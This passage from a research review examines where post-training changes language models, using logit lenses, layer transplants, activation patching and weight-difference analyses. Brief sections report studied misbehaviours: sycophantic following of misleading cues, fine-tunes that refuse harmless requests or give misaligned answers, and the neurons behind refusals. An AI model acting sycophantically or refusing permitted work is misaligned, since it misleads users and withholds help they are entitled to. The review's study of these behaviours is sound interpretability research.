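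The comparison between early and late swaps is still slightly uneven. Zhou measures the last fifth of Llama's layers, which are all in the late block. The late swap therefore edits the measured layers directly, while an early swap can affect them only through the unchanged layers in between. Zhou didn't swap attention modules, so the result can't show that MLPs matter more than attention.

Zhou's follow-up, which used 600 prompts per family and six windows, weakened the result further. The effect of the late swap into the tuned model persisted, at −0.625 nats. The effect of the late graft into the base model fell to +0.070, with a confidence interval that included zero, although it was clearer within the edited layers, at +0.365. Swapping a block just before the late window also made the tuned model settle earlier, by 0.384 nats. Zhou therefore calls the late MLPs the strongest lever among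 those tested but rejects the stronger claim that they form a self-contained module with a sharp boundary. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) reports that released models differ in how far such late changes rely on tuned earlier layers.

### What the late swap did to Gemma's replies

A model could settle later without writing any differently. Zhou checked this in Gemma 3 4B because its late MLPs had large effects in both directions. The tuned model wrote replies of up to 512 tokens, once as released and once with its MLPs in layers 20–33 replaced by the base model's.

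In blind comparisons, judges preferred the released model on 94.7 percent of 225 prompts that called for an assistant's style, and on 93.3 percent of 75 prompts about safety or format. The released model's average score for assistant style was 4.73, compared with 3.93 after the late swap and 4.75 after an early swap. Compliance with requested formats fell from 57 to 41 percent.

Accuracy changed much less, from 51.7 to 48.3 percent on MMLU and from 85.0 to 92.5 percent on reasoning problems. This is what one would expect if late MLPs carried style but not knowledge. However, the tests had only 60 and 40 questions, so the changes amount to two fewer correct answers on MMLU and three more on the reasoning problems. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate loss of knowledge.

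Gemma's tuned late MLPs look necessary for much of its assistant style. It is less clear whether they are sufficient, since Zhou reports that putting tuned MLPs into base models produced noisier behavior across the five families.

### Other comparisons with a lens

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for an engineering reason in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. If a model's prediction settles early, software could save time by skipping the remaining layers. They decoded each layer of Qwen3-4B with the output head and measured the cosine similarity between that layer's scores and the final scores. The post-trained version's scores became similar to its final scores at later layers than the base model's did.

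This result agrees with Zhou's on a model family that both studied, and it uses a measure less affected by final confidence, since multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the cosine. Wei and colleagues attribute the delay to instruction tuning directly optimizing the final output, but pretraining does that too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A simpler measure is the settling layer, the first layer from which the top token no longer changes. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) calls this saturation. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) measured it in six models with the logit lens. In base Llama-3.1-8B, 33 percent of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. More than half of tokens settled that late in each of the five post-trained models, including one that DeepSeek built from the same Llama base.

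The direction of the result matches Zhou's, but the comparison is weak because each model generated its own continuation of the prompt. In one run, the base model fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048. Repeated text is easy to predict, which could by itself make tokens settle at an early layer.

The results also depend on the measure. Hu found that 85 percent of tokens in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, settled in the last quarter of the layers, the highest share of the six models. Wei and colleagues found that the same model's scores in early layers were already similar to its final scores. Both findings can be right, because a small late change in the scores can switch the top token when two candidates are close.

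Wei and colleagues also decoded checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-12B. As pretraining went on, the middle layers became less similar to the final output, and more of the convergence toward that output happened in the last layers. These checkpoints had no alignment fine-tuning, so the shift toward later layers may partly reflect more training of any kind.

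## Swapping layers between the base and the tuned model

A lens shows where two models' predictions differ, but not which weights make them differ. A researcher can test that by moving part of one model into the other and checking whether the behavior transfers too. *The Convergence Gap* did this with blocks of MLPs. Other studies move whole layers, single matrices or activations.

### Moving weights and moving activations

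A layer transplant copies the tuned model's weights for some layers, say 9 to 16 of 32, into the same layers of the base model. The hybrid runs like any other model, so researchers can generate replies with it or test it on a benchmark.

Cross-model activation patching leaves the weights alone and moves what the layers compute:

1. Run the donor model on a prompt and save its residual stream after layer $k$.
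2. Run the recipient model on the same prompt up to layer $k$.
3. Overwrite the recipient's residual stream with the donor's, at every token position or only at some.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and compare the output with its usual one.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). The method keeps the prompt the same and changes the model, as Sun and colleagues explain, whereas ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts.

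The two procedures are sometimes equivalent. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that overwriting the whole residual stream after layer 12 has the same effect as transplanting the embedding and layers 1 to 12, because the later layers receive no other input. Otherwise the procedures test different things. A patch after layer 12 carries the combined effect of all 12 layers, while a transplant of layer 12 alone transfers only the effect of that layer's weights. A researcher can also limit a patch, but not a transplant, to certain words in the prompt.

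Putting tuned parts into the base model tests sufficiency, and putting base parts into the tuned model tests necessity. The two tests can pick out different parts, as an example in Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows. An attention head detects the word "Nobel", and a later neuron combines the head's output with the word "Peace". Disrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the prediction, so all of them are necessary. Restoring the neuron's output is sufficient to repair the prediction, but restoring only the head or one of the words is not.

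A successful patch also doesn't rule out other routes to the same behavior, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. For the same reason, the effects of separate swaps don't have to add up to 100 percent. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) transplants attention weights one block of layers at a time and notes that two blocks can each reproduce most of the same effect.

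Finally, a swap can only locate a difference that exists, and Zhao, Gong and colleagues' block swaps barely changed MMLU scores.

### Why a hybrid can work at all

A hybrid of the two models works only if its upper layers can use the output of its lower layers. This is possible because the tuned model inherits its coordinates from the base.

Prakash and colleagues found that a base model could benefit from a tuned model's activations. They studied prompts that list the contents of seven boxes and then ask what one box contains. Llama-7B answered 66 percent correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82 percent. They found 72 attention heads that accounted for the base model's performance. When they kept only those heads active in the fine-tuned models, accuracy was still 72 to 73 percent. Patching the corresponding activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B improved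 its answers, so its other layers could evidently use them.

Laubrock tested whether the layers of a base model and its SFT version are compatible by joining the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other, in both directions, for OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. A hybrid with incompatible halves would have much higher perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Perplexity stayed between 8.2 and 9.4 for all the OLMo 2 hybrids and between 6.0 and 6.7 for the Apertus ones.

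Layers from a base model and its tuned version may not work together, even though one was trained from the other. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects and transplanted layers between each pretrained model and its checkpoints from the first few training steps. In some runs, the error rate rose sharply within a few steps and then recovered. During that period, the hybrid models made from these transplants showed strong incompatibility, at depths that varied by model and step. The incompatibility was generally smaller by step 10. Researchers therefore need to check that a hybrid still works as a language model before interpreting its behavior.

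### Recombining layers from two fine-tunes

Earlier work transplanted layers to build better models. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted Llama 3.1 8B to solve math problems in languages with little math training data. They fine-tuned one copy on English math problems and another on general instructions in the target language.

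They first restored the math model's first five and last two layers to their base weights, and it kept its gains. The changes in those seven layers were therefore not necessary for the math. They then built hybrids with the language model's layers at the bottom and top and the math model's layers in between. The table gives accuracy on MGSM, a translated set of grade-school problems, averaged over several training runs:

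| Language | Base model | Language fine-tune | Math fine-tune | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

The hybrid beat both of the models it was built from in Swahili and Telugu. It did worse than the math model in Bengali and Japanese, though the best of several layer arrangements slightly beat the math model in Bengali.

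Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that language skills depend mostly on the outer layers and math on the middle ones. The restoration test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the model may simply tolerate losing about a fifth of its updates. The seven restored layers make up 22 percent of the 32-layer network. When the researchers instead restored the weights that had moved least, in any layer, the model preserved its gains only if more than 70 to 80 percent of its parameters kept their updates. Restoring seven middle layers would be a fairer test of whether the outer ones are special.

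They also tried averaging the two models' layers where the parts met, which made no significant difference. They think this is because fine-tuning was too short for the models to drift far apart, and they expect averaging to become necessary with longer training.

### Copying individual matrices

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied individual weight matrices between Gemma-2-2B and its instruct version. They ran both models on math problems, measured the average size of each matrix's output, and ranked the matrices by how much that size differed between the models. Then they copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the 182 matrices (seven in each of the 26 layers) from the stronger model into the weaker.

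With replies of up to 512 tokens, the base model solved 3 of 50 problems and the instruct model solved 15. The best hybrid, a base model with 64 tuned matrices (about a third of the total), solved 7, closing a third of the gap. With limits of 128 and 256 tokens, the best hybrids closed 25 and 20 percent of the gap, respectively.

The samples are too small to support strong conclusions. Yoon and colleagues chose the best number of matrices to copy after seeing the scores on the same 50 problems. Their most striking figure, a "recovery" of 300 percent between two generations of Microsoft's Phi model, comes from the weaker model solving 3 problems, the stronger 4 and the hybrid 6. They always copied from the stronger model to the weaker, which tests whether the copied matrices are enough to improve the weaker model but not whether the stronger model needs them. Their ranking rule led them to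 copy mostly attention matrices into Gemma, so the selection doesn't show that those matrices mattered more.

### A preference effect in the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied cross-model patching to human preferences. The models were Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and its instruct version. The data were 80 prompts from an Anthropic dataset, each with a response $y^+$ that people preferred and a response $y^-$ that they rejected. The outcome was the margin between the two:

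$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations with the tuned model's, one layer at a time. Replacing activations in the middle layers, around layer 8, increased the margin most, while replacing them in the early and late layers changed it little. Substituting random activations had almost no effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning acts through a bottleneck in the middle of the network.

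The reverse patch, which put base activations into the tuned model, barely changed the margin. Chaudhury interprets this as a one-way flow of information. A simpler interpretation is that the middle-layer activations were sufficient to raise the margin but not necessary to maintain it.

The weak effect in the late layers is puzzling, because replacing the base model's whole residual stream after the last layer with the tuned model's should transfer nearly all of the difference between them. Only the final normalization and output head would still come from the base model. Either the patches covered less than the whole stream, or the two models' margins were already similar. If the margins were similar, the large effect at layer 8 would be an artifact of combining the models, since neither shows it on its own.

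The supporting evidence is inconclusive. A regression that predicted the gain from how far each layer's activations moved also singled out layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger movement went with smaller gains. Four principal components reproduced the effect, but Chaudhury puts their share of the variance at about 15 percent in one place and gives a variance ratio of 0.986 in another. If the higher figure is right, the patch kept nearly all the variance. Chaudhury acknowledges that the result covers one model family and part of one dataset, and may not hold for others.

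### Different behaviors, different depths

Laubrock ran transplants in both directions on two behaviors and found them at different depths in the same models. The first was judging whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", is true. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus did this badly, and SFT largely fixed it. The scores below are a sensitivity measure, $d'$, which is 0 at chance, negative when the model leans toward the wrong answer and at most 4.15 for the 300 pairs of statements Laubrock used:

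| Model | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| Base layers 1–8, SFT layers above | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| Base layers 1–16, SFT layers above | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| SFT model | 3.20 | 4.15 |

The SFT models kept their improvement when base layers replaced their tuned layers 1 to 8, but not when they replaced layers 1 to 16, so the improvement depended on something in layers 9 to 16. Putting the first 8 SFT layers of Apertus into the base model raised its score to 1.21, and putting in the first 12 raised it to 4.15.

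The second behavior was judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On textbook summaries, SFT made both models worse at this, and the transplants suggested that earlier layers were responsible. The first 8 SFT layers of Apertus lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.50, even with 24 base layers above them. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers reproduced the full decline. On short chat messages, neither model showed the effect until 16 SFT layers were transplanted. The location of the change therefore depended partly on the type of text, even for the same kind of judgment.

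Laubrock also patched activations at particular words. Patching the SFT model's activations for the negated statement into the base version of OLMo 2 transferred 82 percent of the improvement at layer 12, 33 percent at layer 16 and nothing from layer 20 on. Patching the positions after the statement transferred 37 percent at layer 12 and 97 percent at layer 16. The useful information had evidently moved from the statement toward the answer. Earlier layers may therefore have produced the difference at the statement, even though patching at layer 16 locates it after the statement. In Apertus, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23 percent.

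Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, divided the computation by time instead of depth. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so that later tokens can attend to them. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for 12 narrow behaviors on three models that were already instruction-tuned. They then let the starting model write its answer from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the reverse:

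| | Fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | Fine-tuned model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache gives the starting model the behavior** | Replying in German, refusing harmless requests, sycophancy | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| **Cache is not enough** | Misaligned answers, if the last prompt token is left out (Qwen) | Extracting JSON, parsing sentences, giving pronunciations |

Style and disposition mostly depended on how the model had processed the prompt, especially the system prompt and chat-template tokens. Skills mostly depended on the weights in use while it wrote the answer. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, however, the models relied less on the cache, and behaviors such as replying in German moved toward the upper right cell.

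### The four-cell test

If replacing a tuned model's late layers with base ones removes a behavior, the tuned late layers may have produced it on their own, or they may have needed something that only the tuned early layers supply. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou separates these possibilities by testing the same late-layer swap with the base model's early layers and with the tuned model's.

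Each model is cut at about 60 percent of its depth. Let $U_B$ and $U_T$ be the residual streams that the base and tuned early layers produce, and $L_B$ and $L_T$ the two sets of late layers. This gives four combinations, or cells. To choose what to measure, Zhou runs both models on the same prompt until their top tokens first differ. The tuned model's choice there is $t^+$ and the base model's is $t^-$. The score of a cell is

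$$Y(U,L) = \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \mathrm{logit}_{U,L}(t^-)$$

and the effect of the tuned late layers, first on base input and then on tuned input, is

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_T) - Y(U_B,L_B), \qquad \Delta_T = Y(U_T,L_T) - Y(U_T,L_B)$$

The interaction is $C = \Delta_T - \Delta_B$. If $C$ is zero, the tuned late layers work equally well on either input. If it is positive, they work better after the tuned early layers. All four cells use the same final normalization and output head, so neither can cause the difference.

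Zhou measured this on 600 prompts in five pairs of base and tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and one each from Llama, Mistral and OLMo. On average, with $a$ and $b$ for the scores of the cells with base late layers:

| Input to the late layers | Base late layers | Tuned late layers | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From base early layers | $a$ | $a + 0.759$ | 0.759 |
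| From tuned early layers | $b$ | $b + 2.439$ | 2.439 |

With input from the tuned early layers, the tuned late layers raise the logit of the tuned model's token relative to the base model's by 2.439, which multiplies the odds by about 11. With input from the base early layers, the increase is only 0.759 logits, less than a third as large, and the odds roughly double. The difference between these two effects, the interaction, is 1.680 logits. It was positive in every pair of base and tuned models, ranging from 1.253 in Llama to 2.534 in Mistral.

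Tuned late layers also moved the tuned model's token to first place in 22.3 percent of cases on base input and 51.3 percent on tuned input. A single token choice can affect the rest of a reply. Meta's tuned Llama solved 74.9 percent of GSM8K problems when it kept its own token at the first meaningful disagreement with the base model, and 71.7 percent when Zhou forced it to use the base model's token there.

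OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on math, behaved very differently from the five instruction-tuned pairs. On math prompts, its late layers added 3.430 logits with input from the base model's early layers and 3.275 with input from its own, an interaction of −0.154 that is indistinguishable from zero. The effect was larger than the average for the instruction-tuned pairs but hardly depended on which early layers were used, so the size of a late-layer effect does not indicate whether it depends on the early layers.

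Zhou compared seven published models built from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts. The interaction was lowest in OpenMath2, at −0.535. In Tulu 3, it rose from 0.458 after SFT to 1.732 after DPO and 2.202 in the final model. Later stages might tie the layers more closely together, but each checkpoint diverges from the base model at different tokens, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of each stage. Additional training on code or biomedical text left the interaction near zero on these prompts, so further training alone doesn't create it.

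### The same answers, learned from two kinds of request

Published models differ in too many ways to show what causes the interaction, so Zhou trained pairs of LoRA fine-tunes that differed only in how the prompt specified the answer's format (plain text, JSON, XML or reversed). One model in each pair received ordinary instructions naming the format, while the other received meaningless codes, such as "::DAX::", and had to learn which format each code meant. The target responses, number of updates and LoRA settings were identical.

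Zhou trained each kind three times on each base model, with different random seeds. The table gives the interaction in each run:

| Base model | Kind of request | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary instruction | 0.83 | 0.37 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 3.88 | 9.87 | 5.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary instruction | −4.55 | −6.22 | −3.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | −2.45 | −2.50 | 2.91 |

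Using codes raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Both kinds of fine-tune used the requested format at least 99.8 percent of the time, and their weight changes were similar in size. Neither a behavioral test nor a weight norm would therefore reveal the difference.

A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already recognize a request for JSON, and the retrained late layers can use that information. The early layers wouldn't already recognize "::DAX::" as a request, so they would have to learn that too. The experiment doesn't test this mechanism. The results show a shift toward dependence on the tuned early layers, but new cues didn't always make the late layers dependent on them. In five of the six Llama fine-tunes, the interaction was still negative, meaning that the tuned late layers worked better on base input.

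The four-cell test changes how to interpret evidence that a behavior appears late. If replacing the tuned model's late layers with the base model's removes the behavior, the tuned late layers are necessary for it. They may not be sufficient, and for instruction tuning they usually seem not to be. This may be why, in *The Convergence Gap*, adding the tuned late MLPs to base models had a weaker and less certain effect than removing them from tuned models.

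The interaction is symmetrical, though, so rearranging its terms gives the extra effect of the tuned *early* layers when tuned late layers follow them. The interaction shows that the two halves work better together, but not which half depends on the other.

A near-zero interaction is informative only when the swap itself has a clear effect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a near-zero interaction for the carried digit in arithmetic, based on 15 pairs of problems. But in a separate test on 64 controlled problems, the main patch changed the target digit's log-probability margin by less than 0.02 nats, so there was hardly any effect that could interact with anything else.

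### States that neither model produces

In ordinary use, a tuned model's late layers never receive a base model's residual stream. A hybrid of the two models might therefore behave oddly because its layers are mismatched, not because of anything learned during fine-tuning.

This alone could produce a positive interaction. If mixing the halves only blurred the predictions, so that both mixed cells scored zero, the interaction would be $Y(U_T,L_T) + Y(U_B,L_B)$. The second term is normally negative because the base model prefers its own token, so the sum is positive whenever the tuned model is more confident than the base model.

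Several of Zhou's results count against this explanation. OpenMath2's late layers worked on base input without apparent harm. In the controlled experiment, both fine-tunes had moved about equally far from the base model, yet their interactions differed by several logits. *Same Targets, Different Computation* also reports more direct checks:

- **A rotated residual stream:** rotating one model's activations to fit the other's, using a separate half of the prompts, changed the interaction only from 1.609 to 1.615.
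- **An unlucky cut:** the interaction was positive in all five pairs at every cut tested, from 40 percent of the depth (1.667 on average) to the last layer alone (0.340).
- **An unusual token:** at randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56 percent as large as at the first one.
- **An artificial shared text:** it was 1.51 when the models read text the tuned model had written and 1.49 when they read text from the base model.

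These checks make a simple technical fault unlikely, but the hybrids still do some things that neither original model does. On base input, tuned late layers changed the top token in 48.6 percent of cases but promoted the tuned model's token in only 22.3 percent. In about a quarter of all cases, the hybrid switched to some other token. On tuned input, this happened in less than 2 percent. Zhou presents the interaction as a local measure of how well the halves work together, and acknowledges that it does not describe how a hybrid would behave when writing freely.

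Laubrock also found hybrids that scored outside their parents' range. On the authorship task, the Apertus hybrid with 8 SFT layers at the bottom scored −0.50, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT model. With only the first SFT layer, it scored 0.73, better than either parent. As a control, Laubrock tested the same transplants on judging simple factual statements, a task that SFT had barely affected, and the hybrids stayed within or close to their parents' range. But the models were well above chance on that task. On authorship they were close to chance, so a small disturbance can easily reorder their answers. Laubrock did not run a fairer control, using a task that the models find as hard as authorship and that SFT left unchanged.

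## Whether attention or MLP weights carry the change

Most transplants move whole layers, each containing an attention module and an MLP, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Two studies from April 2026 subtracted the base weights from the tuned weights module by module and reached opposite conclusions.

### Opposite answers from subtracting weights

Sun and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. In all three, the MLP matrices changed more on average than the attention matrices. The MLP's gate matrix, which helps set how strongly each neuron fires, changed especially much in the 3B model. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with its instruct version and reports that every change above a "salience floor" was in the attention matrices.

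The two studies measure different things. Sun and colleagues plot what their captions call "relative" changes but give no formula. If they divided each matrix's change by that matrix's norm, as "relative" suggests, the MLPs' larger size can't explain the result, though smaller base weights in the MLPs could. Liu and colleagues count only changes above a threshold and don't give its value for this comparison. Wang's comparison of the same pair shows that the MLP weights did change, so those changes must all be at or below the threshold.

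An average and a floor can rank the same two modules in opposite orders. Here is an invented example:

| Module | How its weights moved | RMS change | Weights above a floor of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 percent by 0.001, the rest by 0.0001 | 0.00014 | 1 percent |
| MLP | all by 0.0002 | 0.00020 | none |

The MLP moved further on average, but all the changes above the floor are in attention. The choice of measure could therefore explain the whole conflict, though the Llama and Qwen models were also trained differently, which may contribute. Applying both measures to the same pair of checkpoints would show how much the floor matters, but neither study reports doing so.

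Liu and colleagues also note that none of the 50 MLP neurons they had linked to refusals overlapped with the changed weights. This adds nothing to the first result, because no MLP neuron can overlap with the changed weights if no MLP weight is above the floor.

*PRISM* contains a real case of two measures disagreeing. Its researchers, at IBM, applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers to Granite-3.3 8B, after a stage of extra training on reasoning data that they call mid-training. By relative norm, the MLPs changed about twice as much as attention during reinforcement learning, 0.0006 compared with 0.0003. But the researchers also counted the weights that moved by more than 1 percent of their own value, and by that count two attention matrices came first:

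| Matrix | Changed by RL after mid-training | Changed by RL straight from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Key | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Value | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Output | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| MLP gate | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| MLP up | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| MLP down | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In a count of weights that changed by more than 1 percent, a weight that moved by 1.1 percent counts the same as one that doubled, while a norm gives the doubled weight far more influence. The count also tends to be higher for matrices with many weights near zero, because even a tiny change to such a weight can exceed 1 percent of its value. The differences between matrices are small in any case.

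The two columns show why such rankings should not be given much weight. After mid-training, reinforcement learning raised the model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by about 12 points. Applied directly to the base model, it helped much less, and scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed near zero. Yet it changed the matrices in nearly the same proportions both times. The researchers conclude that the pattern comes from the optimization itself, so it is weak evidence of which matrices hold what the model learned.

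Their mid-training runs support the same conclusion. Adding science data barely affected the total relative weight change (0.175 compared with 0.177), but the weight changes with and without that data had a cosine similarity of only 0.52. After identical reinforcement learning, the model trained on science data scored 52.9 percent on expert-level science questions, while the other scored 35.5 percent.

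### Weight patching, one component at a time

Sun and colleagues treat the size of the weight changes as background. Their main evidence comes from weight patching, which gives the base model the tuned weights of a single attention head or MLP neuron and measures how much of the tuned model's internal response to an instruction returns. It works as follows:

1. Run the tuned model on prompts that contain an instruction, such as to reply in capital letters, and on the same prompts without it. The average difference in the residual stream, at one layer and position, is a direction $v$ that represents the instruction.
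2. Choose the layer at which adding $v$ to the base model best restores the behavior. The default was layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 27 of 40 in Llama-2-13B.
3. Score a model on a prompt by how similar its residual stream at that layer is to $v$. Call this score $F$.
4. Copy the tuned weights of one component $c$ into the base model and compute $F$ again.

The effect of the component is the share of the gap between the two models that the copy closes, averaged over prompts:

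$$E(c) = \mathrm{mean}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c,\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}{F(\text{tuned},\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}\right]$$

A value of 0 means the tuned weights of $c$ restore none of the signal on their own, and 1 means they restore all of it. For a neuron, the copy includes its column in the gate and up matrices and its row in the down matrix, a total of 12,288 weights in Llama-3.1-8B. For a head, the copy includes its slices of the query and output matrices, about 1.05 million weights. The copy excludes keys and values because several heads share them in newer Llama models.

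Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B one. Sun and colleagues therefore rank neurons with an approximation that takes seconds. It multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that weight and adds up the products. Of the 1,000 neurons that exact patching ranks highest, the approximation finds 80 percent in the 3B model, 53 percent in the 8B and 49 percent in the 13B, so the neuron rankings for the larger models are less certain.

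### From early neurons to late ones

In the proposed mechanism, early MLP neurons create the instruction signal, attention heads in the middle layers collect it and pass it on, and late MLP neurons turn it into words. Restoring the early neurons brought back much of the behavior, while restoring the middle heads brought back little, which supports the first step.

To connect the neurons to the heads, Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads that mattered most when they patched activations. For each head, they looked for the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes did most to supply the input that head needed. They then checked how many of these neurons weight patching had also picked out, and averaged over six formatting instructions:

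| Model | Overlap for the best head | Average over 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 34.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 36.5% |

These models have more than 100,000 neurons below the chosen layer, so two random sets of 200 would hardly overlap. Chance is too weak a baseline, though, because some of the overlap follows from the arithmetic. Both the tracing and the approximation that ranks the neurons multiply weight changes by a gradient, and the tracing's gradient is the part of the full gradient that passes through the head's input.

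Sun and colleagues measured how close the base model's next-token probabilities came to the tuned model's. Disabling the top late neurons quickly destroyed compliance with the capital-letters instruction. Restoring them recovered much of it, while restoring late attention heads recovered little. The late neurons also promote recognizable words, such as ones about capitalization.

The division between heads and neurons also appeared in Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-3B, although the researchers didn't separate early components from late ones in these models. The Qwen result makes it harder to explain the conflicting findings on weight changes by model family. Liu and colleagues found no MLP change above their floor in a larger model from the same family, yet the tuned MLP weights in Qwen2.5-3B evidently have some effect.

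Two features of the method favor MLPs. First, it never restores a head's value weights, which *PRISM* found among the most frequently changed by reinforcement learning. A head that learned to pass on different information might look useless for this reason alone. Second, the experiments that restored the top 5 percent of each kind of component restored more tuned weights in MLPs than in attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 5 percent of the heads is about 34 heads with 26 million weights, while 5 percent of the neurons is about 11,500 neurons with 106 million weights, four times as many.

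Sun and colleagues used the scores to merge a coding model and an instruction-following model, both built from Llama-2-13B, taking each component mostly from the model in which it scored higher. The merged model scored 54.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, compared with 40.3 for a plain average of the two models' weights. This supports using the scores to compare a component across models, but it doesn't show that neurons matter more than heads.

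### Changed attention patterns in heads that barely changed

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) makes the strongest case for attention. It tests models on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user writing "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. It compares checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement-learning stage of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. That stage made the models more responsive to the cue in 12 of 13 tests.

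To find out whether attention accounted for the increase, they ran both checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on the same prompt and exchanged their attention patterns, the weights $a_{ij}$ that each head gives to earlier positions. The exchange covered six middle layers, 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo. Everything else, including the MLPs and the values that attention averages, still came from the receiving checkpoint. If $S$ is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong answer, the share of the difference that the exchange moves is

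$$M = \frac{S_{\text{after exchange}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}$$

With suggested-answer cues, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both models and in both directions. The checkpoint from before reinforcement learning became more responsive to cues when given the later checkpoint's patterns, and the later checkpoint became less responsive when given the earlier one's. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

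In the first round of control experiments, some random sets of Tulu layers moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, as much as the chosen layers did. These sets included layer 17, which contains the head that contributes most to writing the cued answer into the residual stream. The second round excluded layer 17, the middle layers, and the layers containing the heads that read the cue. None of the 20 random sets in either model moved as much as 0.3 of the difference. The middle layers clearly matter, but in Tulu the same difference can also act through layer 17.

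The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning changed the attention weights in these layers, because a head's pattern depends on the vectors it receives as well as its query and key weights. A change in an earlier MLP could alter the pattern while the head's own weights stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues also exchanged only the queries, which moved 0.54 to 0.57 of the difference in OLMo. This result has the same limitation, because a query is the product of a weight matrix and an incoming vector.

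In a comparison of base and aligned models, copying the base model's query and output weights for the most important heads into the aligned model barely changed how often it gave in to the cue. Copying one whole attention layer also had little effect. However, copying the early layers of the SFT model into the base model made the base model give in more often. The heads' own query and output weights therefore don't account for the difference between base and aligned models, even though the behavior depends on those heads.

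Attention heads with their pretrained weights can evidently behave like tuned ones if their input changes. Gupta and colleagues left all the weights of the Llama-3.1-8B base model unchanged and added a single direction to its residual stream at layer 12. The direction was the average difference between the SFT model's activations and the base model's. The base model then chose the cued wrong answer on 87 percent of 120 questions, compared with 78 percent for the SFT model. A random direction had no such effect. However, the altered base model answered only 40 percent of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 79 percent for the SFT model, and 45 of the 120 questions also appeared in the data used to compute the direction.

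Reinforcement learning could still have changed the middle layers' query weights, since the weight copies compare base and aligned models and the pattern exchange compares two later checkpoints. The results also come mainly from multiple-choice tests, and these heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

According to Gupta and colleagues, *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B share the heads that carry a user's stated opinion, and that post-training strengthens them. Post-training may not have changed the heads' own weights, though, because a head can also have more effect when its input changes.

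### Refusals and late MLP neurons

The case for MLPs is clearest for refusals. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) attributes the writing of refusals to late MLPs. Liu and colleagues looked for the individual neurons involved. They measured refusal by the gap between the average score of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They ran the model on a harmful request and again with letters transposed in its key words, which disrupts the model's recognition of the request. Each neuron's importance is

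$$I_n = (d \cdot w_n)\,(\tilde{a}_n - a_n)$$

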